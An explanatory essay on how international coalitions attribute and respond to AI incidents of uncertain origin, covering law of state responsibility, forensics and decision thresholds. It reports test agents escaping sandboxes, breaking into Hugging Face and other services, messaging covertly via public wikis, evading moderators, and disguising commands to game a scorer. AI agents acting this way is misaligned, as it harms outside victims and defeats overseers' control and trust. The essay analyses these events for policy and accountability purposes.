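# Why international coalitions may split over a dangerous AI incident of uncertain origin

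## What states must agree on after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or nearly causes serious harm. A model from one country may run on computers in a second and do its damage in a third, so several governments have a stake in the response. They often try to respond as a coalition, which may be a standing alliance such as NATO, a United Nations (UN) body such as the Security Council, or a group formed for the occasion. Some parts of the response are the same whatever happened, but the rest depend on who or what caused the incident, and nobody may be able to show that for the first days or weeks.

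### What counts as an incident

Governments do not share a definition of an AI incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which came out of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025, compares four definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property or the environment, whether it came from a system's development, use or malfunction. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses and unverified claims. The European Union's AI Act is narrower than both of these. Some thresholds in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, are very high. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*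 (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.

The experts in London also disagreed about whether deliberate misuse counts as an AI incident. Some definitions exclude it when the system worked as its makers intended, for instance when a fraudster uses a deepfake tool to make deepfakes. Early in a crisis, when nobody knows the event's origin, a government using such a definition can't tell whether it has an incident to report. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because it covers both use and malfunction.

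### The steps of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) divides it into technical, legal and political attribution. Two of the four lawyers who wrote the paper work in China and two in Europe, so this division is probably as neutral as any available.

Technical attribution is the forensic work of tracing an AI incident to a model, an operator and a machine or network. Legal attribution determines whether the act counts as a state's own under the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state has committed a wrongful act. Most lawyers take these rules from articles that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Political attribution is a government's declaration of whom it holds responsible, and it is called public attribution when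 made openly. No government is obliged to make such a declaration, and Kastelic (2022), *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats it as a sovereign choice. Canada goes further and holds that a state that accuses another need not publish its grounds, according to the collection of national positions maintained by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

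Technical evidence can identify the source of an attack without establishing who authorised it. NotPetya, malicious software that spread out of Ukraine in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. In 2020 US prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, based partly on reused code and overlapping infrastructure. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, regard the technical question as resolved but find no public record of who authorised the software to spread beyond Ukraine. They also judge the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010, but find no document naming the unit or commander that authorised it.

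### Five origins for one event

Suppose that over two days intruders break into power companies' control networks and hospitals' record systems in several countries. Substations trip, hospital staff switch to paper records, and investigators find signs that an AI model carried out most of the intrusion. At least five explanations fit these facts.

If a state caused the incident on purpose, the victims can demand that it stop and repair the damage. If it refuses, they may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise break international law. These must not involve force, and must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. The victims could act in self-defence if an intrusion were grave enough to amount to an armed attack. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as a military cyber command, even if an officer exceeds orders. Malik and colleagues apply the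 same rule to autonomous systems that these organs deploy, so a government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

The attackers may also be criminals seeking a ransom. A criminal affiliate carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the US east coast, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) leaves the case unscored for that reason, although the attack was plausibly autonomous. Police respond to such crimes by seizing servers, tracing payments, and arresting and extraditing suspects, but most of this work goes through the government of the country where the gang is based, which may be unwilling to help. Yet Chen and colleagues are firm that harbouring hackers, tolerating them or even giving them money or tools is not enough to make their acts the state's. That leaves due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable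 steps against serious harm to other states from its territory. This duty is a weak basis for a joint demand, since the United Kingdom, in a position recorded on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, doubts that state practice has yet made it a binding rule for cyberspace.

The intrusions may also have begun as an accident at a developer. In 2026 models from the US company Anthropic broke into real outside systems during security tests. *Deviant Machines* (2026) traces how the company's explanation changed, although nobody doubted which models had done it. In July the company called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools) than a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend. It took this view partly because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation. By September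 it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing so. The difference matters because a faulty test set-up can be repaired in one place, while a model that discounts evidence is a problem wherever it runs. In either case the sensible response is to stop the test, warn the victims, hand over the logs and compensate for the damage. The company's home government has to make sure this happens. It may have to deal with several firms at once, because developer, integrator and operator can each plausibly blame another, and their contracts often keep them from seeing one another's data.

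Someone may instead have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, alter and run on private machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Because no developer can recall the copies, the response is to search for the user and improve defences at the hospitals and power companies. Suspicion may fall on the country where the model came from, but publishing a model is legally very different from instructing or controlling the person who uses it.

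Finally, the incident may be a loss of control, meaning that an AI system is acting outside the control of those who built or run it, with no clear way to regain that control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same words. The urgent task is then to contain the system everywhere it runs, since punishment would not stop it. Containment requires help from the developer and from every state whose data centres host a copy.

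Governments could argue for a long time about whether an event counts as a loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the existing definitions and found no common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Anthropic's test incidents would plausibly meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the safety report's. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent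 and ends in human extinction. They worry that without such a scale, officials will raise undue alarm over lesser events and make people more sceptical of serious ones. Experts also differ widely on how likely a severe case is, so some governments will initially doubt that one has occurred.

The five stories can overlap. A criminal may release an autonomous agent and then lose control of it, or a military tool may spread further than its commanders ordered. Two governments can then each be right about part of what happened and still want different responses. The suspected state's role also depends on what happened. It is the opponent if it attacked, but if one of its companies had an accident, it may be the only state that can access the logs or order a shutdown.

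### From detection to responsibility

Much of the response can start before anyone settles on one of these explanations. The incident-handling guide from NIST, the US standards agency, starts with preparation, moves through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence for loss of control: detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. Neither sequence includes assigning blame. States need to do that and to warn each other, which gives a joint response six steps.

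| Step | What the coalition does | Must members agree on the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Confirms that the failures are connected and that an AI system played a part | No |
| Notify | Warns other governments and the operators of similar networks | No, if its definition of an incident covers misuse |
| Contain | Isolates networks, blocks accounts, shuts down computers | No for local measures; partly for drastic ones |
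| Investigate | Preserves logs and establishes what happened | No, but members must agree on who may examine what |
| Attribute | Names a responsible party, or states that it cannot | This is where members try to reach agreement |
| Hold responsible | Demands repair, prosecutes, imposes sanctions or takes countermeasures | Yes, for anything joint |

Most of the early steps are worth taking whoever caused the incident. Reports on crisis exercises call these "no-regret" measures, and one example is cutting an infected hospital network off from its neighbours. States can also issue warnings before they know who was responsible. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for international escalation include AI's causal role, severity, spread across borders and near misses, and none of them requires identifying a culprit.

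The right way to contain an AI incident depends partly on its cause. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, where fast interactions between systems run away from their operators, from adversarial loss of control, where a system works against attempts to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. An adversarial system calls for deliberate, escalating measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them early would return the situation to where it started. Measures inside a single data centre raise few diplomatic problems. Shutting down power grids could affect billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases with extremely high-confidence verification and approval from the highest political authority. Coalition members can therefore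 isolate a hospital network while they still disagree about the cause, but they need some shared view of it both to accept a blackout and to agree to end one.

Investigators can start without a suspect under a fact-finding mandate, which authorizes them to establish what happened. States may tolerate such an inquiry even if they would never accept an attribution mandate, which lets investigators name who did it.

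When states choose a response, the law gives them more than one option. Kastelic points out that countermeasures require legal attribution, but retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats, does not. Chen and colleagues add that a political declaration alone cannot justify countermeasures. A coalition whose lawyers disagree about legal attribution can therefore still expel diplomats together, provided its members suspect the same state. Even a well-supported finding may not lead to legal consequences or compensation. Across the eleven cases in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, both were nearly absent, although technical attribution was comparatively strong.

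### How a coalition fails

The simplest failure is that the coalition makes no decision. The hospitals are still working on paper, and after two meetings the members have not issued a joint warning, opened an inquiry or made a demand. Individual governments may act alone in the meantime.

A coalition can also fail when its members decide separately and take measures that each make some sense alone but undo one another. One government, treating the incident as an attack, might expel the suspected state's diplomats and cut network links with it, while an ally, treating it as an accident, asks the same state's engineers to come and help shut the model down.

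A member government can also withdraw from the joint statement, the sanctions or the inquiry. The coalition then loses whatever that government was contributing, which may be logs, data centres or votes. The threat of withdrawal alone can lead the other members to drop a decision in order to keep the coalition together.

Differences in how states respond to an incident should not by themselves count as a coalition failure. Under the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, countries would report incidents in a common way but respond according to their own policies. Governments also differ in how often they publicly accuse others. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compared 164 public attributions by four governments: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Japan made so few that its silence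 after an AI incident would be weak evidence of a split.

Some delays are justified. Kastelic warns that haste or political bias can lead a government to accuse the wrong state, and that intruders plant false clues for that purpose. Countermeasures against an innocent state breach international law, and a mistaken claim of self-defence could start a war. Some coalition members may also lack the means to check an ally's evidence. But waiting for proof can mean never acting. Estonia's position, also in the CCDCOE collection, is that an accusing state needs "not absolute certainty but what is reasonable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally, in which early action may be ineffective or harmful and late action may leave society exposed.

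The harm from a delay depends on which step is delayed. Waiting a month to accuse anyone may do little harm if the networks are already isolated and the logs are safe, but waiting a month to warn other hospitals is hard to defend, whatever the incident's origin. To tell whether a coalition was cautious or paralyzed, one would want to know what it did while it waited, whether the hesitant members said what evidence would change their minds, and whether they acted once that evidence arrived.

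## Tracing an incident to a model, a company and a state

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is an AI model attached to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue on its own. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own and had escaped from a security test. Hugging Face did not identify their owner alone, even though technical attribution will rarely be easier than in this case, where both companies were American, they cooperated, and no state was behind the attack.

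### Following the evidence outwards

Investigators begin with the victim's logs, which record logins, commands and network connections. The victim holds these logs and can usually work out from them what the intruder did and when, unless the intruder has deleted or altered them. Attacks by AI agents can leave a large volume of records to analyse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company first tried to analyse with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but most models of that class are American. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials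 (passwords and access tokens) in-house. It finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A hospital without that hardware and expertise might have had to wait until a provider lifted the block.

The connections in the logs lead to other machines, often rented servers, and the companies that run them hold the customer and traffic records. They usually release these only to police or courts in their own country. The records won't identify an attacker who rented a server under a false name or took over someone else's. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and worked from there. They kept tools and stolen credentials in somebody else's account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they passed commands through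 a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An investigator who stopped at the first machine would have blamed the Modal customer, who had only failed to set a password.

Hugging Face got further in tracing its attack than most victims would. While stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal machine. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from those logs and matches them with Hugging Face's own logs. If the machine had been in another country, accessing it might have raised legal questions.

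The harness around the model also leaves traces, such as prompts, session logs and habitual sequences of commands. Some remain on the victim's systems and more on the servers the attacker used. Hugging Face recognised early that its intruders seemed to be running on a harness for security research. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a criminal case in which investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a staging server, which showed that the thieves had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. But anyone can obtain the popular harnesses, so recognising one does not identify its user. Attackers can also forge this kind of trace. Whoever sabotaged the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea copied a telltale fragment of North Korean malware into their own. US prosecutors later blamed Russian military intelligence,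 in the same indictment that covered NotPetya.

Agents may even falsify evidence without anyone asking them to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined transcripts of the OpenAI agents' work on terms that OpenAI set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and all the changes METR saw were small. Still, a developer's transcripts are usually the best evidence of what a model did, and a few of these were wrong in places.

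Identifying the model that wrote the commands is harder from outside. If the model ran on a developer's servers, the developer has the account, the prompts and the outputs, and can compare them with the victim's logs. If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, the only such record is on the attacker's own machine, and knowing the model's name does little to identify the attacker. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on two models that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. Hugging Face's disclosure had considered two other possibilities, a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open-weight model that had none.

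The operator is whoever started the agents. Account registrations, payment records and internal orders can identify that person or group. The developer, the operator's employer or sometimes an intelligence service holds these records. Stolen accounts often make identification harder. One of the OpenAI agents found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents, so the account names in the victim's logs belonged to innocent people.

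Investigators still have to establish intent. For human attackers, they look at orders, the choice of targets and what happens to the stolen data. For agents, they can also use the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, but normally only the developer has it. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI said the same at first. METR, which had some 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The difference hardly matters in a security test, but if the agents had been inside a power grid, a similar mistake about whether they were spying or preparing to switch it off could be very dangerous.

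### The Hugging Face timeline

The two companies' own accounts give the following sequence for 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs start leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. By 26 May some of them have reached the internet through it. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags the agents' activity. Staff on call decide that the test can continue. |
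| 4–7 July | The agents overload Artifactory and it goes down. OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control, blocks the known flaws and resumes testing. |
| 8–9 July | Agents build a new message board and get out through another unknown flaw. The first action that Hugging Face later recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories. The last recovered action dates from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. |
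| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, says that it does not know which model the attacker used, and adds that it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
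| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible. |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the activity in May at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

The attack was quick. The daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July alone. It took another week to find out whose agents were responsible.

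Accounts differ on who deserves credit for that. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to Reuters' sources in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face had gone public and contacted the FBI. Both versions are consistent with the technical report. OpenAI's own tool did raise an alert on 19 July, but for a later break-in by test agents into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing connected the two incidents at that point. If the agents had stayed within bounds on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start looking.

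The known scope of the incident also kept growing after the culprit was identified. The agents had used one of the four outside accounts as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers, speaking at Black Hat, traced the first message board to May, when agents stuck on their tasks discovered that they could write files where other agents would find them. On 13 May an agent had already used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for a missing file, and on 26 May others used six such tokens to set up a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack. If a coalition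 had agreed on a response on 21 July, it would have relied on the wrong number of victims and a start date two months too late.

### What linked the agents to OpenAI

The companies found the link by comparing evidence they had gathered separately. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it knew its attacker had taken them. It then told OpenAI that the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation.

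Hugging Face therefore had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, but it is unclear when the company noticed the hostname, and its disclosure on 16 July mentions no suspect. The data the agents took was another lead. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to belong to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. Few intruders would want those datasets unless their own model was being evaluated on one of the tests.

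With enough time, Hugging Face and the FBI could plausibly have identified OpenAI without its help. Establishing what OpenAI had done would have been much harder. A hostname in an attacker's traffic may belong to the attacker or to another victim whose server the attacker is using, or someone may have planted it. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own Artifactory server, so much of the evidence would also have fitted an outside hacker who had attacked both companies. Only OpenAI had the test schedule and the transcripts, which showed that the agents had started inside the company and that no employee had told them to attack anyone. Without OpenAI's admission, it would probably have been almost impossible to establish that the attack was an accident.

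### If the developer stays silent

OpenAI did stay silent about another incident, which crossed a border. In May, agents from a different OpenAI test began using DSEwiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and when the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst in early July.

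The public heard of this on 4 September. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had searched the open web for stray agents, using suggestions from a Chinese model, Kimi K3, about where to look. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

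The researchers' evidence was good but circumstantial. About half of the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI, and the posting stopped abruptly after visits from addresses with ties to the company. But anyone can name an account OpenAIResearcher, and a competitor might do so to embarrass the company. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* acknowledges gaps in the researchers' knowledge of what the agents had done. The researchers were also lucky that the agents had left thousands of messages on a public site. Outsiders would have found very little if the agents had talked over a private server.

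Within days, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) extended the list of sites, and *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) described a campaign in May against RubyGems, which distributes software written in Ruby. The agents got around its email checks, opened accounts and uploaded more than 100 malicious files, which turned a related documentation site into a tool for fetching web pages. They also tried at least six times to exploit a flaw that could expose other users' credentials, but it is unclear whether they succeeded. Outsiders again discovered the activity, which took four months to become public.

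Governments can shorten such delays when the developer is subject to their laws. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the gravest. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but American courts can demand documents. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* considers how agents' notes could become evidence under the federal rule on what the parties to a lawsuit must hand over.

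None of this works well against a company in a rival state. Schneier on Security says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident "would be an international crisis". That seems right, given the evidence Hugging Face would have had. Intruders had taken credentials for its private network and its staff messaging, copied its source code, and encrypted some of the data before moving it out. If the traffic had also contained a Chinese laboratory's hostname, American investigators would very likely have interpreted all this as espionage. They could have requested the laboratory's records through diplomatic and judicial channels but could not have forced anyone to produce them.

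The Chinese government might have denied everything in good faith. On 17 July OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. A government that questioned its laboratory that day would have received an honest but wrong answer, and would have had to retract its denial within the week. A suspicious rival would probably have concluded that the denial had been a lie.

### Other developers and an earlier espionage campaign

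After the Hugging Face attack, other developers reported similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies. Anthropic's own assessment, also from September, covers four incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of an isolated environment, while a set-up mistake had already connected Anthropic's to the internet.

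A victim would find it hard to tell these accidents apart from each other or from a deliberate attack. Attribution was uncontroversial because each company acknowledged its own model. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only those that a developer chose to acknowledge or that outsiders happened to find, and nobody knows how many others there have been.

Anthropic faced the opposite problem in the espionage campaign that it made public in November 2025. It could see the model and the accounts, but not the people behind them. The company had noticed suspicious use of Claude that September. The attackers had posed as employees of a security firm and used the model to target about thirty organisations, succeeding against a few. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) relays that the model carried out attacks itself as well as advising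 on them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but China denied the accusation.

Anthropic presumably had excellent evidence for the technical steps, since it had the prompts. But it gave outsiders little with which to check the link from those accounts to the Chinese state. A government that trusts the company or has its own intelligence can accept the finding, but other governments have no particular reason to. The case also shows that a model's nationality says little about who used it or where the targets were, since the model was American, the alleged operator was Chinese, and the targets were in several countries.

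### When a company's accident becomes a state's responsibility

Even if everyone accepts that a company's test agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and damaged hospital systems in another, the laboratory's home state may not have broken international law. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for its own organs and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. An ordinary AI company is neither, and the commission's commentary adds that state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The hospitals would have to sue the company, probably in its home country's courts.

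Article 8 makes an exception for private parties that carry out the conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have read this strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a looser standard, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the ICJ declined to follow it in 2007.

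By that standard, a research grant or a defence contract would not make a laboratory accident the state's act. A general duty on companies to assist the intelligence services, which China has had in law since 2017, would not do so either. It would be different if a ministry had commissioned the laboratory to see whether its agents could get into foreign hospitals. A state that has effective control of an operation is responsible for it even if the people carrying it out ignore particular instructions. If the ministry had only ordered a test in isolation, the state would probably not be responsible. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not normally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully.

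Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The classic case is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the students' initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the continuing occupation, once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the authorities had decided to keep the hostages. A minister does not adopt an AI company's accident by defending the company on television or apologising for the accident. But the situation would closely resemble the Tehran case if the government learned that the company's runaway agents still had administrator access to a foreign power grid and told the company to keep that access.

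If the laboratory belongs to the government, however, its conduct counts as the state's. Steptoe mentions cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a message board. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as the United Kingdom's, and nobody has to establish that the state controlled it. If the same accident happened with the same model at Anthropic, no state would be responsible.

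Even then, the victim state must show that the conduct breached an obligation, which is hard to do for an accident. The rule against intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, which an accident lacks. France holds that intruding into another state's computer systems can violate that state's sovereignty, but the United Kingdom doesn't accept a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Two allies could therefore agree on every fact and on whose agents were involved, yet disagree about whether anyone had broken international law.

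Due diligence avoids the question of control because it concerns the state's own conduct. An early precedent is the *Trail Smelter* case, in which an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a private company's smelter that had damaged land in the US state of Washington. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ stated more generally that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That case arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. Britain has expressed doubts about whether the duty binds states in cyberspace, but it is still the most natural legal basis for a complaint about a laboratory accident.

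The word "knowingly" causes most of the difficulty. If OpenAI's agents had attacked hospitals in France, the US government could have said that it knew of no danger beforehand. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs by 27 June, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's, and no US law required the company to share what it knew. By 16 July law enforcement knew of an attack, but not whose agents had carried it out. From 21 July at the latest, the government could no longer have claimed not to know. It would then have had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the agents had stopped, the logs were safe and the victims had what they needed, most of which OpenAI was doing anyway.

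A government should not be able to escape its duty of due diligence by deliberately staying uninformed. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the ICJ described due diligence as including a certain vigilance over private operators. How much vigilance over AI laboratories this requires is unsettled. But four of the largest developers acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other people's systems, so a government that requires no reporting of such events would have trouble arguing that the next one was unforeseeable.

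Proof is also somewhat easier here. The court in *Corfu Channel* recognised that a victim state often can't get direct evidence from territory that another state controls, and allowed it to rely more freely on inference, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A victim of escaped agents would still have to settle whose territory matters, since the company, the data centre and the hijacked relay may be in three different countries. Its remedies would also be limited. No treaty makes states pay for AI accidents regardless of fault, as one does for damage from falling satellites. A state that breaches due diligence is responsible for its own negligence, so the victim could demand that the state act and make good the harm it failed to prevent, but could not treat the intrusion as that state's attack.

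## Why an unknown origin divides states that want to act together

A state that demands compensation for a laboratory accident and a state that retaliates for an attack are acting on different accounts of the same event. In the first weeks neither account is certain, so governments have to act on probabilities. They can reach opposite decisions even if they trust each other, have the same evidence and agree on how strong it is.

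### How sure a state needs to be

Suppose that investigators of the hospital and power-company intrusions suspect a particular state, and one ally proposes joint sanctions. If the suspect is guilty, a government that joins gains an amount b, because the sanctions may end the intrusions or discourage the next ones. If the suspect is innocent, the government loses an amount c through lost trade, the suspect's reprisals and a damaged reputation. With p as the probability of guilt, joining brings an average of pb − (1 − p)c, while staying out brings nothing. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

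p ≥ c / (b + c)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to b, so a small state and a large one can have the same one. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That makes c ten times b, which gives a threshold of about 0.91.

The table applies the formula to five states that all put the probability of guilt at 0.6.

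| State | c/b | Threshold | Average result of joining, in units of b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.5 | Joins |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | +0.4 | Joins |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | Joins |
| D | 2 | 0.67 | −0.2 | Refuses |
| E | 4 | 0.80 | −1.0 | Refuses |

All five states have read the evidence correctly, but they differ in b and c. State A may have hospitals that are still offline, which makes b large, and state E may buy most of its energy from the suspect, which makes c large. If new evidence raises p to 0.7, D joins, and at 0.8 E does too. Below 0.2, no state joins. The five therefore agree only when the evidence is very weak or very strong.

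A, B and C would all vote for sanctions if they had to decide today, but they may disagree about whether to wait. Suppose that decisive evidence will arrive in a month. A state that waits avoids accusing an innocent party, but the delay destroys part of b, the gain from acting against a guilty one. At p = 0.6, C should wait unless the delay would destroy more than two-thirds of b. The threshold is one-third for B and one-sixth for A, because a mistake would harm A so little. If the delay destroys half of b, A and B want sanctions now, while C wants to wait.

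In a report on cyber crisis games, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), one player described the same tension, saying the group had to "hurry up and wait", stalling for time while also taking forceful action. The less certain the players were that a government was behind an attack, the more slowly and tentatively they responded.

Governments that disagree about an incident's origin can still agree on containment if its benefits exceed its costs whatever the origin. Suppose isolating a hospital network costs 1 and prevents damage worth 3 if a state is attacking, or 2 if the cause is an accident. The expected benefit is then at least 2, so a government that puts the probability of an attack at 0.1 and one that puts it at 0.9 can both support the measure. But drastic steps again require a minimum level of confidence about the origin. If a nationwide shutdown costs 10 and prevents damage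 worth 15 from a spreading AI system but only 4 from an ordinary criminal, a government needs to be about 55% sure that the cause is a spreading AI system before the shutdown is worthwhile.

### Agreement among many governments

Many coalitions can act only if every member consents. NATO works by consensus, and the European Union can impose sanctions only if all 27 members agree. Suppose that each member finds the evidence sufficient with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all members agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, in a group of five, and 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, in a group of 27. For the larger group to have an even chance of agreeing, each member would need to be convinced with a probability of about 97.5%.

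An exercise about a crisis over Taiwan raised a similar worry in Europe. Among its lessons, European Values Center (2026) lists unanimity as a "structural vulnerability" and describes small groups of states as a way to speed up crisis management. By the calculation above, a group of five is roughly ten times as likely to agree as a group of 27. However, the smaller group has fewer data centres, diplomats and markets to act with.

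The 6% figure depends on members judging independently. If all 27 read the same file from investigators they trust, and accept or reject it together, they agree to act 90% of the time, the same rate as for a single member. If they judge together in half of all cases and separately in the other half, the figure is about 48%. Shared evidence can therefore remove most of a large group's disadvantage.

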